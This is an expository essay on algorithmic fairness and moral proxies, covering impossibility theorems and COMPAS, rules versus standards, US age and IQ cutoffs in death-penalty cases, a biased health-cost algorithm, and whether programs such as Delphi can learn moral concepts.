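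Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for programs that give each person a probability instead of a label. They require the scores to be calibrated within each group, so 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 in either group should reoffend. The average score of reoffenders must also be the same in both groups, as must the average score of people who do not reoffend. No method can meet all three conditions unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

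The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

This means that *x* = 1 − *y* for a base rate of 50 per cent and *x* = (1 − *y*)/4 for a base rate of 20 per cent. Both equations can be true only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, in which case every prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to estimates made by judges as well as those made by computers.

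### The COMPAS dispute

These results became famous because of COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using their answers to questions about matters such as earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with police records for the next two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures:

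| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the figures. If white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27 per cent according to the identity, so most of the gap would have remained.

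*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but had little effect on the two error rates. ProPublica also measured reoffending by counting new arrests rather than new crimes, which is harder to correct. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the patrols may account for part of the difference in base rates.

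### Competing parts of justice

One response to the theorem is that each criterion captures a real part of justice, and that unequal base rates make these parts conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues say that, outside a few special cases, people can always find natural grounds for calling a set of risk scores biased. On this view, courts can only decide which unfairness is worse, and the answer may depend on how they use the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of using COMPAS to choose who receives helpful services instead of who stays in prison. A higher false positive rate for Black defendants would then hardly seem unfair to them, though the formula and figures would be the same.

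If fairness is a matter of degree, it helps to know how much unfairness there is to share out. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate this for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that a weighted sum of the violations of Kleinberg's three conditions equals:

(mean squared error of the scores) × (one group's share of the reoffenders − its share of everyone else)

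In the example with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the first group makes up 71 per cent of the reoffenders and 38 per cent of the others, so the total unfairness across the criteria is about a third of the mean squared error. Making the scores more accurate reduces this total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one criterion to another, and in Elzayn and Goldin's experiments many of the usual adjustments mostly did this. But violations in opposite directions cancel out in the total. They point out that this cancelling is arithmetic and not a moral claim, since being unfair to one group in one way does not make up for being unfair to the other group in another.

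*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers changing the base rates instead. People may behave differently if they know how a program will classify them, so the right penalties could in principle bring two groups to the same rate of offending. All the fairness criteria could then be met at once. But the authorities would have to attach different consequences to the same label depending on a person's group, which most people would consider unjust.

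### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines people who are each given a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A program uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The program ignores the rooms and uses the best available evidence, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

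Suppose that room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land as their labels suggest, ten of the twenty people in each room get heads. Yet the figures differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

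The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have odds closer to even. It satisfies only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, calibration within groups, even though the two rooms have equal base rates.

This is a good argument against treating equal error rates as part of the definition of fairness, because one clear counterexample refutes a definition. Its implications for courts are less clear. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room number, has been a basis for oppression and affects the features that programs use. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of a reply to him, some of the criteria he rejects may still be necessary for some of the systems in widest use today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a program is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could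 improve it without an unreasonable cost to others. The coins are not a counterexample to this view, because neither room is disadvantaged and nobody could improve the predictions. But a definition based on this view would have to include the terms "disadvantaged" and "unreasonable".

Even calibration may not be a requirement of fairness. The usual argument for it is that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Among the people COMPAS rated high risk, ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. So even if the scores were perfectly calibrated by race, a judge looking at a Black woman's score would still have to decide whether to read it as a Black defendant's or as a woman's.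 Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group made up of the people a program got wrong. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which miscalibration is unfair and another in which it is not.

Hedden adds that when a fair prediction leads to unjust results, the remedy may be to change something other than the prediction. A charge for driving into a city at rush hour may be hard on poor commuters, but the council could keep the charge and cut their taxes. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, similarly traces the impossibility to the habit of judging decision procedures in isolation. This is sensible advice for a government that can change taxes or policing, but a judge deciding about bail can't change either.

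### Deciding case by case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European anti-discrimination law requires a judge to decide each case. Courts have to determine who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how serious the harm is, and whether the practice is justified. Legislators deliberately avoided fixed thresholds, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that automating fairness in Europe may be impossible. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that a court may find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness test, and may also allow a system that disadvantages one group if the system pursues a legitimate aim proportionately.

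Wachter and colleagues still want courts to use statistics, as evidence that informs a ruling but doesn't settle it. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. Roughly, it compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as qualifications. Deciding which respects are relevant is partly a moral judgment. If a bank compares only loan applicants with equal incomes, it will miss any disadvantage a group suffers because employers underpay its members.

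European law is weaker evidence about justice than the title of their article suggests. Legislators deliberately left out the thresholds but could have included some, as they did for adulthood, so their choice does not show that no formula for unjust discrimination exists. Judging each case separately does not avoid the conflict between fairness conditions either. If the base rates differ and a judge sometimes makes mistakes, her estimates will fail at least one of Kleinberg's conditions, however carefully she considers each defendant.

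Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that flexibility also lets would-be discriminators pick whichever measure makes their system look best. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but neither the Act nor its 2026 amendment specifies how to measure it. These duties apply to many such systems only from December 2027, so the courts have had little chance to settle the question.

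### Exact formulas and moral choices

Nobody had settled the dispute by the end of 2026. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a program as fair. If the data about two groups differ at all, the program will fail some comparison no matter how many others it passes, even if the base rates are equal. But their theorem counts every difference between the groups as a possible unfairness, and the coins in Hedden's two rooms differ without any injustice. They therefore proved only that a checklist will always miss some differences, and deciding which differences matter takes a moral judgement.

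*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) returns to the role of history by comparing two systems for deciding where to send the police, one based on records of past crime and the other on cameras that show offences as they happen. Both may have the same unequal error rates, so the statistical criteria can't distinguish them, yet relying on the records seems worse if they partly reflect years of biased policing. The paper proposes asking whether the evidence would still be good evidence in a similar world without the injustice. As in Nozick's example of the thief, history can make one system less just than another with identical figures. The test also has the same limitation as a definition of justice, because nobody can apply it without first knowing what was unjust. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) makes the related point that equal error rates do not ensure equal justice in a society whose basic structure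 is unjust.

Justice could still be reducible even though the formulas conflict. A flat map cannot preserve both the areas and the angles on the globe, yet areas and angles are purely geometrical. One very complicated descriptive formula might give each criterion its proper weight in every case, and Jackson would expect such a formula to exist. But the impossibility theorems don't help anyone find it, and until somebody does, people have to choose between the simple formulas for moral reasons. They make a similar choice when they decide what to predict, such as arrests instead of crimes, or the cost of a patient's care instead of how much care she needs.

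A court choosing between equal predictive values and equal false positive rates has to decide whether it is worse for a high-risk label to be less reliable for one group or for harmless people in one group to get that label more often. Both quantities can be calculated exactly, but the calculation doesn't settle which disparity is worse. Someone who knows that the false positive rates are equal can still sensibly ask whether the program is fair, so this remains an open question in Moore's sense. Chouldechova, whose equation relating the two quantities started much of this debate, describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

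## When a measurable proxy is good enough for a moral rule

A customer's dog runs around a restaurant, barking and eating off the floor, so the owner hangs up a "No dogs" sign. She wants to stop people annoying her customers, but the sign mentions only dogs. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used an example like this in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) to explain what rules are. A rule-maker has a purpose, picks a feature that usually goes with it, and makes a rule about the feature. The rule then binds people even when following it doesn't serve the purpose. If customers could bring in any dog that seemed unlikely to annoy anyone, the sign would do no more than ask people not to be annoying.

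Such a rule can be over-inclusive, as when the sign keeps out a dog asleep in a handbag, or under-inclusive, as when it lets in a man shouting into his phone. Schauer thought that every rule is at least potentially both, because one that has matched its purpose so far may still meet an exception. The rule about armed bipeds shares this weakness with a speed limit, though its mistakes are far more serious. But the mere fact that a proxy leads to mistakes can't be a reason to reject it, or we would have to reject nearly every rule we live by.

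### The price of a rule

The usual alternative to a rule is a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which leaves a judge to decide afterwards what was reasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two by what they cost. A rule costs more to make, because legislators have to study roads and accidents before they set a speed limit. A standard costs more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court has to work out the answer each time. If *F* is the cost of making the law and *c* the cost of applying it once, the rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases is greater than:

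(*F* for the rule − *F* for the standard) / (*c* for the standard − *c* for the rule)

Suppose a rule costs £1,000,000 to make and £100 to apply, and a standard costs £100,000 to make and £1,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 1,000 cases. Speeding easily exceeds that number, but writing detailed rules for a kind of accident that happens once a century would waste money.

Kaplow also pointed out that a rule can be complex. Legislators could write down everything a judge would consider under the standard, but they usually find this too expensive, so their rules end up over- and under-inclusive. McDowell would say that in ethics it is impossible. Even if he is right, a simple rule may still be worth having, because the harm from its mistakes may be less than the expense of judging every case.

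### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers cars, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart later used the term "open texture" for the fact that no definition of a general word, however careful, settles every case. But he thought the words were enough to settle the plain cases. Lon Fuller disagreed, and asked about patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car, yet Fuller thought the rule obviously did not forbid the memorial. In his view, nobody can apply even the plainest rule without asking what it is for.

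A physical description helps with open texture but not with over-inclusion. If the park banned everything heavier than 150 kilograms, nobody would need to argue about whether roller skates were allowed. But the ban would keep out Fuller's truck and any police horse, and it would let in a moped. The word "vehicle" at least reflects some shared sense of what is dangerous in a park, while the weight limit is more precise but doesn't reflect that sense.

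*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested whether people rely on a rule's text or its purpose when judging whether someone has broken it. In the first experiment, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant's ban on dogs and the reason for it. Of those who considered a customer with a quiet dog, 90 per cent said the customer had broken the rule. The figure was 48 per cent for a guide dog and 27 per cent for a robot dog that behaved like a real one.

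A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, used four rules, one of which was John's rule against wearing shoes in his house, meant to keep it clean. The percentages below are estimates across all four rules:

| Type of case | Example from John's house | Judged to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks text and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Breaks only the text (over-inclusion) | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
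| Breaks only the purpose (under-inclusion) | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Breaks neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

The text mattered more than the purpose, as Hart would have expected, but the purpose clearly mattered too. Volunteers with legal training gave similar answers. The one exception was the ban on vehicles in the park, probably because the over-inclusive case was a toy car, which most people did not think was a vehicle.

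The result also depends on how the experimenters ask. In a third experiment, Struchiner and colleagues used unclear cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting at the wheel, and asked each volunteer only one type of question. Judgements that someone had broken the rule now correlated about as strongly with other people's judgements of blame (0.61) as with their judgements about the rule's wording (0.55). In a fourth experiment, people were influenced more by moral purposes when they answered spontaneously and kept closer to the wording when they answered analytically.

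These experiments are about whether someone broke a rule, which is different from whether he did anything wrong. A person can consistently say that the guide dog's owner broke the rule and that the restaurant should let him stay. In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), which covered 15 countries, Hannikainen and colleagues suggested why people prefer to follow a rule's text. When two players had to give matching answers without talking, they kept closer to the literal meaning. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can still usually agree on what its words mean.

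### Letting a rule bind when it is wrong

Following a rule even where it seems to defeat its own purpose can look perverse, but it can produce fewer mistakes than letting officials decide when to depart from it. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 90 cases out of 100. An official who may depart from it corrects six of its ten mistakes, but also wrongly departs from it in nine of the other 90 cases. He ends up with 13 wrong results instead of ten.

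In general, let *e* be the share of cases the rule gets wrong, *h* the share of those mistakes that the official corrects, and *f* the share of right results that he overturns. His discretion reduces the number of mistakes only if *he* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*), which means that:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If a rule is right 90 per cent of the time, letting the official overrule it reduces errors only if he is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. In the example he is only six times as likely, so letting him overrule the rule would add errors. This threshold rises as the rule becomes more accurate.

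Rules also have advantages unrelated to how many mistakes they produce. People can plan their lives around a rule without knowing the values of whoever will apply it. Struchiner and colleagues quote the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who argue that even angels would need definite rules unless they were all-knowing, because they would disagree about what was right. A rule also makes it harder for an official to favour friends or to be harsher with people of another race. But it guarantees only that people who share the feature it mentions get the same treatment, even if they differ in the way that matters.

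Schauer took the argument further in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He thought officials who claim to rely on judgement usually rely on generalisations too, but untested ones drawn from personal experience. For this reason he defended much police profiling. Airport officials searched a man called Sokolow because he fitted the profile of a drug courier, and found drugs. Sokolow argued in court that fitting a profile was not a reasonable ground for suspicion, and lost.

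Miller objects that discretionary judgement is not just rough profiling, because he thinks we need it to answer questions about a particular case. If Jones fits the profile of a burglar but has a conclusive alibi, a detective can rule him out however closely he fits. Miller is right about this, and since the detective has a fact that the profile leaves out, it is a good reason not to decide a case by profile alone. But the detective's judgement still relies on a generalisation, because an alibi works only if nobody can be in two places at once.

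Miller's longer example is Robert Black, whom a jury convicted in 1994 of murdering three girls. There was no forensic evidence, and the case for any one of the murders might have failed alone. But the court allowed the prosecution to present them as a series, together with an abduction that Black had carried out in a similar way. Miller says the decision was unique at the time, so nobody could have predicted it from earlier cases. Even if that is true, a new judgement can sometimes be stated as a rule. The court had a reason that other people could understand and reuse, and prosecutors relied on the same "signature" to secure Black's conviction for a fourth murder in 2011.

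The strength of Miller's objection therefore depends on whether the official has relevant information that the rule leaves out, and whether he uses it well.

### Eighteen years

The U.S. Supreme Court has used age as a proxy for culpability in death penalty cases. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he broke into Shirley Crook's house in Missouri, tied her up and pushed her off a railway bridge into a river, where she drowned. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), five of the nine justices held that no state may execute a person for a crime committed before the age of 18. They reasoned that young people are less to blame for what they do because they are generally more reckless and more easily led than adults, and their characters are still forming.

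The majority admitted that age is an inexact guide to maturity, both above and below 18. But it thought the law had to draw a line somewhere, and society already used 18 for many other purposes.

Missouri wanted juries to keep considering each defendant's maturity. The majority refused because it feared that the brutality of a murder would overpower any argument based on youth. The prosecutor had even told the jury that Simmons's age made the crime worse. The majority did not expect experts to do much better. Psychologists find it hard to tell passing immaturity from lasting depravity at that age, and psychiatrists have a rule against diagnosing antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18. In the formula's terms, the majority doubted that *h* would be much larger than *f*.

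Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented. She accepted that 17-year-olds are less mature on average, but said the Court had no real evidence that juries could not take immaturity into account, as they already do with other factors that are just as hard to measure. She seems to be right about the evidence, since the majority relied on psychologists' views and one prosecutor's speech rather than a study of verdicts. She also argued that age is much less closely tied to culpability than intellectual disability is. Intellectual disability is defined by impairments that make people less culpable, while a person can be 17 without being immature.

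### Seventy points

A numerical cutoff for intellectual disability did worse than one for age, even though it was the closer proxy. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court banned the execution of people with an intellectual disability and left the states to decide how to identify them. Florida's courts required an IQ score of 70 or below before they would hear any other evidence. After a judge excluded two lower scores, Freddie Lee Hall, who had murdered a young woman in 1978, was left with scores between 71 and 80. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as disabled, but this no longer counted under Florida's rule. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), five justices held that the rule was unconstitutional.

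The average IQ score is 100 and the standard deviation is about 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below average. But scores vary with health, practice, lucky guesses and the examiner's manner. According to the majority, a score of 71 generally means that the person's true score is between 66 and 76, with 95 per cent confidence. This implies a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and a "true score" is the average that someone would get over many tests, one test would let people present further evidence at these rates:

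| True score | Chance if the cutoff is 70 | Chance if the cutoff is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 70 | 58% | 99% |
| 74 | 8% | 73% |
| 80 | Under 1% | 4% |

An IQ cutoff of 70 excludes about two in five people whose true score is exactly 70. A cutoff of 75 rarely excludes them, though it admits many people whose true scores are above 70. Admitting those people is a much easier mistake to accept, since they gain only a chance to present more evidence. In Hall, the Court did not challenge the states that used a strict cutoff of 75 or higher, so its decision left room for a number with a margin of error.

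Imprecision only partly explains why the Court accepted an age cutoff but rejected Florida's IQ cutoff. In Simmons's case, the justices made age itself the test, so a birth certificate shows who meets it. In Hall's, the test was a medical condition with three parts: low intellectual functioning, difficulty in coping with everyday life, and onset in childhood. An IQ score measures only the first part, and not exactly. Florida had disregarded all the evidence about the other two because of this one imperfect measurement.

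Florida also had a better method available, since clinicians regularly diagnose intellectual disability from school records, medical histories and accounts of how a person copes day to day. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Florida could not name a single medical professional who supported its cutoff. No comparable method exists for finding the few 17-year-olds who are as culpable as adults. A mistake under Florida's rule could also lead the state to execute someone whom the Constitution protected, whereas a mature 17-year-old wrongly protected by the age limit can still spend his life in prison.

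### Five scores above the line

*Hamm v. Smith* (2026) gave the U.S. Supreme Court a chance to say how courts should treat several IQ scores at once. Joseph Smith, who murdered a man in Alabama in 1997, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires an IQ of 70 or below for a finding of intellectual disability. Smith's highest score, median (74) and mean (74.6) are all over that limit. But a federal district court heard experts on both sides, considered how he had coped at school and in daily life, and found that he was intellectually disabled.

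On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without answering the question. According to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the dismissal, which leaves the ruling in Smith's favour in place.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor defended the district court's approach of weighing all the evidence together. She quoted the statement in Hall's case that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", and noted that none of the experts, including Alabama's own, had used a formula to combine Smith's scores. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wanted clear methods for combining scores. Without them, he wrote, whether a defendant lives or dies will depend on which expert a judge finds more credible, and the lower courts had admitted that Smith's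 case largely depended on this. He also thought it made little sense to replace case-by-case judgement with a fixed rule in 2002 and then decide case by case who falls under the rule.

Alito is right to worry that two defendants with the same scores and similar lives might get different rulings because they had different judges. But his remedy would remove less of the disagreement than it seems to. He cites research suggesting that a person's higher scores are the better guide, while an association of disability specialists told the Court that when all the scores are near the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them. Somebody would have to settle that dispute before choosing a formula.

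The U.S. Supreme Court opinions also mention that a prisoner has a strong reason to score low if he will be executed with a score of 75 but spared with a 65. A Texas court used this to discount another man's low score, though the Supreme Court later rejected its reasoning. The suspicion applied less to Smith, because two of his scores came from his schooldays, long before a low score could benefit him.

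### Health costs and health needs

A proxy can fail even when nobody is trying to cheat, as a hospital program shows. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that chose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care instead, because insurers have good records of costs and sicker people usually cost more.

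The link was weaker for Black patients. They cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they found it harder to get care. The program automatically selected anyone whose score was in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. If the program had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients' share of those selected would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

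The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Someone who checked only whether it did what its designers had asked would have found nothing wrong. Doctors could decide whom to enrol, but they corrected only a small part of the gap.

Obermeyer and his colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a fairly simple remedy, a version of the program that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84 per cent on their measure. The new version still used a proxy, since a count of illnesses is not the same as need, but the proxy was more closely linked to need. In 2019, New York's regulators wrote to the company that owned the program to demand that it stop any discrimination. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from such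 tools.

### What an adequate proxy needs

These disputes were all about how often the proxy was wrong, for whom, and what happened next, not about whether culpability or need reduces to something measurable.

The link between the proxy and the purpose has to hold for each group, in the places where people will use the proxy, and as circumstances change. A small average error isn't enough, because an average can hide a large error for one group, as it did with health costs. The only way to check the link is to measure the purpose some other way, at least in a sample. Obermeyer and his colleagues could do this because they had patients' medical records as well as their bills. If the proxy is the only evidence anyone collects, it may fail for years without anybody noticing.

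A proxy is also unsafe if people can gain by breaking its link to the rule's purpose. Some change the feature being measured, as a guerrilla does when he takes off his uniform. Others exploit a feature they can't change. Before the murder, Simmons told two friends, aged 15 and 16, that they could get away with it because they were minors. A motive to change the feature does no harm if the change also serves the purpose. Drivers who slow down only to avoid a fine still make the road safer. The motive is harmful when the proxy is easier to satisfy than the purpose, which is why a school record from before the crime is better evidence of intellectual disability than a test taken on death row.

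The remaining errors must be tolerable, which depends on their kind as well as their number. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, as with the two IQ cutoffs. Choosing between these mistakes requires a moral judgement, as does choosing between fairness criteria. A more accurate test makes the choice less pressing but doesn't remove it.

Appeals should also be allowed, but only where review is likely to do more good than harm. If the number is wrong about 1 per cent of people far from the line, the formula above implies that a reviewer there must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. If it is wrong about 40 per cent of people close to the line, the reviewer needs a ratio of only more than 1.5. It therefore makes sense to rely on the number far from the line and on a reviewer near it, which is roughly what the decision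 in Hall's case requires. If leaving a mistake uncorrected is ten times as bad as making a new one, the required ratios are a tenth as large. Where reviewers do no better than chance, as the majority feared of juries judging teenagers' maturity, an appeal adds little except delay and another opportunity for prejudice.

An appeal must also come before the harm is done. A patient the hospital program overlooked can join next month, but an appeal can't help a man an autonomous weapon has already shot. Unless a person checks each target first, a proxy for innocence has to be good enough without appeals.

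## Whether machines can learn to apply moral concepts without a definition

A uniform, a birthday and an IQ score are proxies that somebody chose in advance. People learn moral words from examples rather than from lists of such features, and computer programs can learn from examples too. Philosophers disagree about whether a program could learn a moral concept this way, or only another proxy for one.

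### The argument from uncodifiability

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement. They reason that a computer works from step-by-step instructions, so it can exercise moral judgement only if such judgement can be codified. Like McDowell and others, they hold that it cannot. Groff and Symons (2023) similarly think that Aristotle's idea of full moral virtue cannot be treated in a straightforwardly algorithmic way.

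The usual reply is that nobody has to write the moral rules. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers match the examples. Guarini, a philosopher who has built such programs, points out that they follow rules, such as the equation that determines each unit's output, but not moral rules.

This reply is correct, but a trained program is still a finite set of instructions. If it gave the right moral verdict in every possible case, its parameters would amount to a code for morality, even if nobody could read it, and the uncodifiability thesis would be false. So anyone who accepts the thesis in this strong form has to say that every program would judge some possible case wrongly. That is a weak reason to deny that programs can exercise moral judgement, since every human judge makes mistakes too. And if a computer could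 in principle simulate a brain, the same argument would count against people.

Purves and his colleagues doubt that a computer could reproduce everything in a human mind. They suggest that moral judgement may require conscious experience, and they believe most philosophers of mind think a robot could not have it. But if the lack of consciousness is the obstacle, the argument no longer depends on the claim that morality cannot be codified.

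McDowell's claim was about rules a person could write down and apply mechanically. Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short enough for someone to use as a premise in practical reasoning. Morality might have no surveyable code but still have a code that fits into a few billion numbers, and nothing McDowell says about kindness rules this out.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Miller accepts that a weapon can learn, but denies that it can learn anything about morality, because he thinks it has no capacity for moral discernment. If it gets better at sparing innocent people, in his view, it has only got better at complying with non-moral proxies, which may include combinations of physical features that no programmer chose.

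Miller presents this as a consequence of irreducibility, but it needs another premise. A child's eyes and ears also respond only to light and sound, yet children learn to recognise innocence. If moral properties are irreducible, they are so for both child and machine, so Miller needs another difference between them. He mentions that computers have no consciousness and do not care about anyone, but he would have to show that this prevents them from classifying cases correctly.

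Joris Graff suggests a different obstacle in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024). He thinks moral competence requires a practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how. A machine that learns from examples may generalise wrongly, because it does not share what Wittgenstein called a "form of life", the common activities and reactions that lead people to draw the same lesson from the same few cases.

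A learner can agree with every example it was taught and still go wrong in many ways. Suppose we describe acts by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the act hurts somebody and whether that person agreed to it. This gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of act. If a teacher goes through 20 of them and says which are cruel, the learner could sort the remaining 12 in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, all of which fit the lessons. With six features and the same 20 lessons, the number would be 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion.

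Every learner therefore has to favour some ways of continuing over others. McDowell thought children favour the right ones because they share a nature and an upbringing with their teachers. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* considers whether hormones, feelings and awareness of one's own body also contribute to moral sensitivity, and whether engineers could imitate them.

But a program favours some continuations too, partly because of its design and partly because of everything else its developers have trained it on. If that includes a large share of what people have written about one another, it may continue much as we would, even without a body or a childhood. Graff's argument is a good reason to expect some strange mistakes, but it can't tell us how common they will be. (He allows that such machines may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where this skill matters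 less.)

### Jack, Jill and Delphi

Guarini's experiments began with Jonathan Dancy's reply to the learnability argument. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral principles. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections.

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's first attempt, a network trained on 22 cases. In the training cases, it was permissible for Jack to kill Jill if innocent lives were saved, but not if he made lots of money. The network then did fairly well on another 38 cases, but it could not give a reason for any of its verdicts. It could also treat men and women differently if the training did not include the same acts by both Jack and Jill.

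A later network had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. It received each case one phrase at a time, starting with who acted, then whether that person killed the other or allowed them to die, and then the motives or consequences. Guarini based some of the cases on Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous example, in which kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. In eight of the training cases, somebody escaped an imposed burden like this. Killing to escape it was impermissible, but allowing the other person to die was permissible. The network applied this distinction in all 66 test cases where it arose.

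Guarini then examined the network's internal states. Killing and revenge pushed a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering pushed it towards the permissible side. The network classified cases of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but surprisingly, on one statistical measure, its internal state for the case he examined was closer to those for permissible cases. Guarini thinks the best explanation is that the network had learned something like rough principles, under which killing always counts against an act but other features can outweigh it.

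This would not support Dancy's holism, and Guarini had already questioned Dancy's suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). But the result is weak evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the verdicts. Such networks can also learn that a feature counts for some acts and against others, if it does so in the examples.

The network also did not learn what innocence is. Some of its cases mentioned the suffering of "innocents", but Guarini had decided who was innocent before he entered the case. The network received the whole phrase as a pattern across eight input units, and nothing in the network would have been different if the phrase had been about violinists.

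In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. The situations were described in ordinary English, whereas Guarini had used a few dozen cases written in coded phrases. On examples outside its training data, Delphi's judgements matched people's 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model of the period.

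Delphi often handled small changes in wording well. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It called throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Nobody had given it a definition of rudeness, and it would be hard to write one that covered cases like this.

The test examples, however, came from the same collection as the training examples, so they were new but not very unusual. Members of the public sent Delphi more than four million queries, including less familiar ones. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, they soon got it to produce racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as "okay", and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. The 92.8 per cent figure therefore shows how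 well Delphi had learned to answer one kind of question, but is much weaker evidence that it had learned the concepts involved.

### Testing language models

Researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models, which developers train on an enormous amount of human writing. These models do well when judged by what people prefer to read. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that people rated a model's moral evaluations as better than those written by humans. Other studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column.

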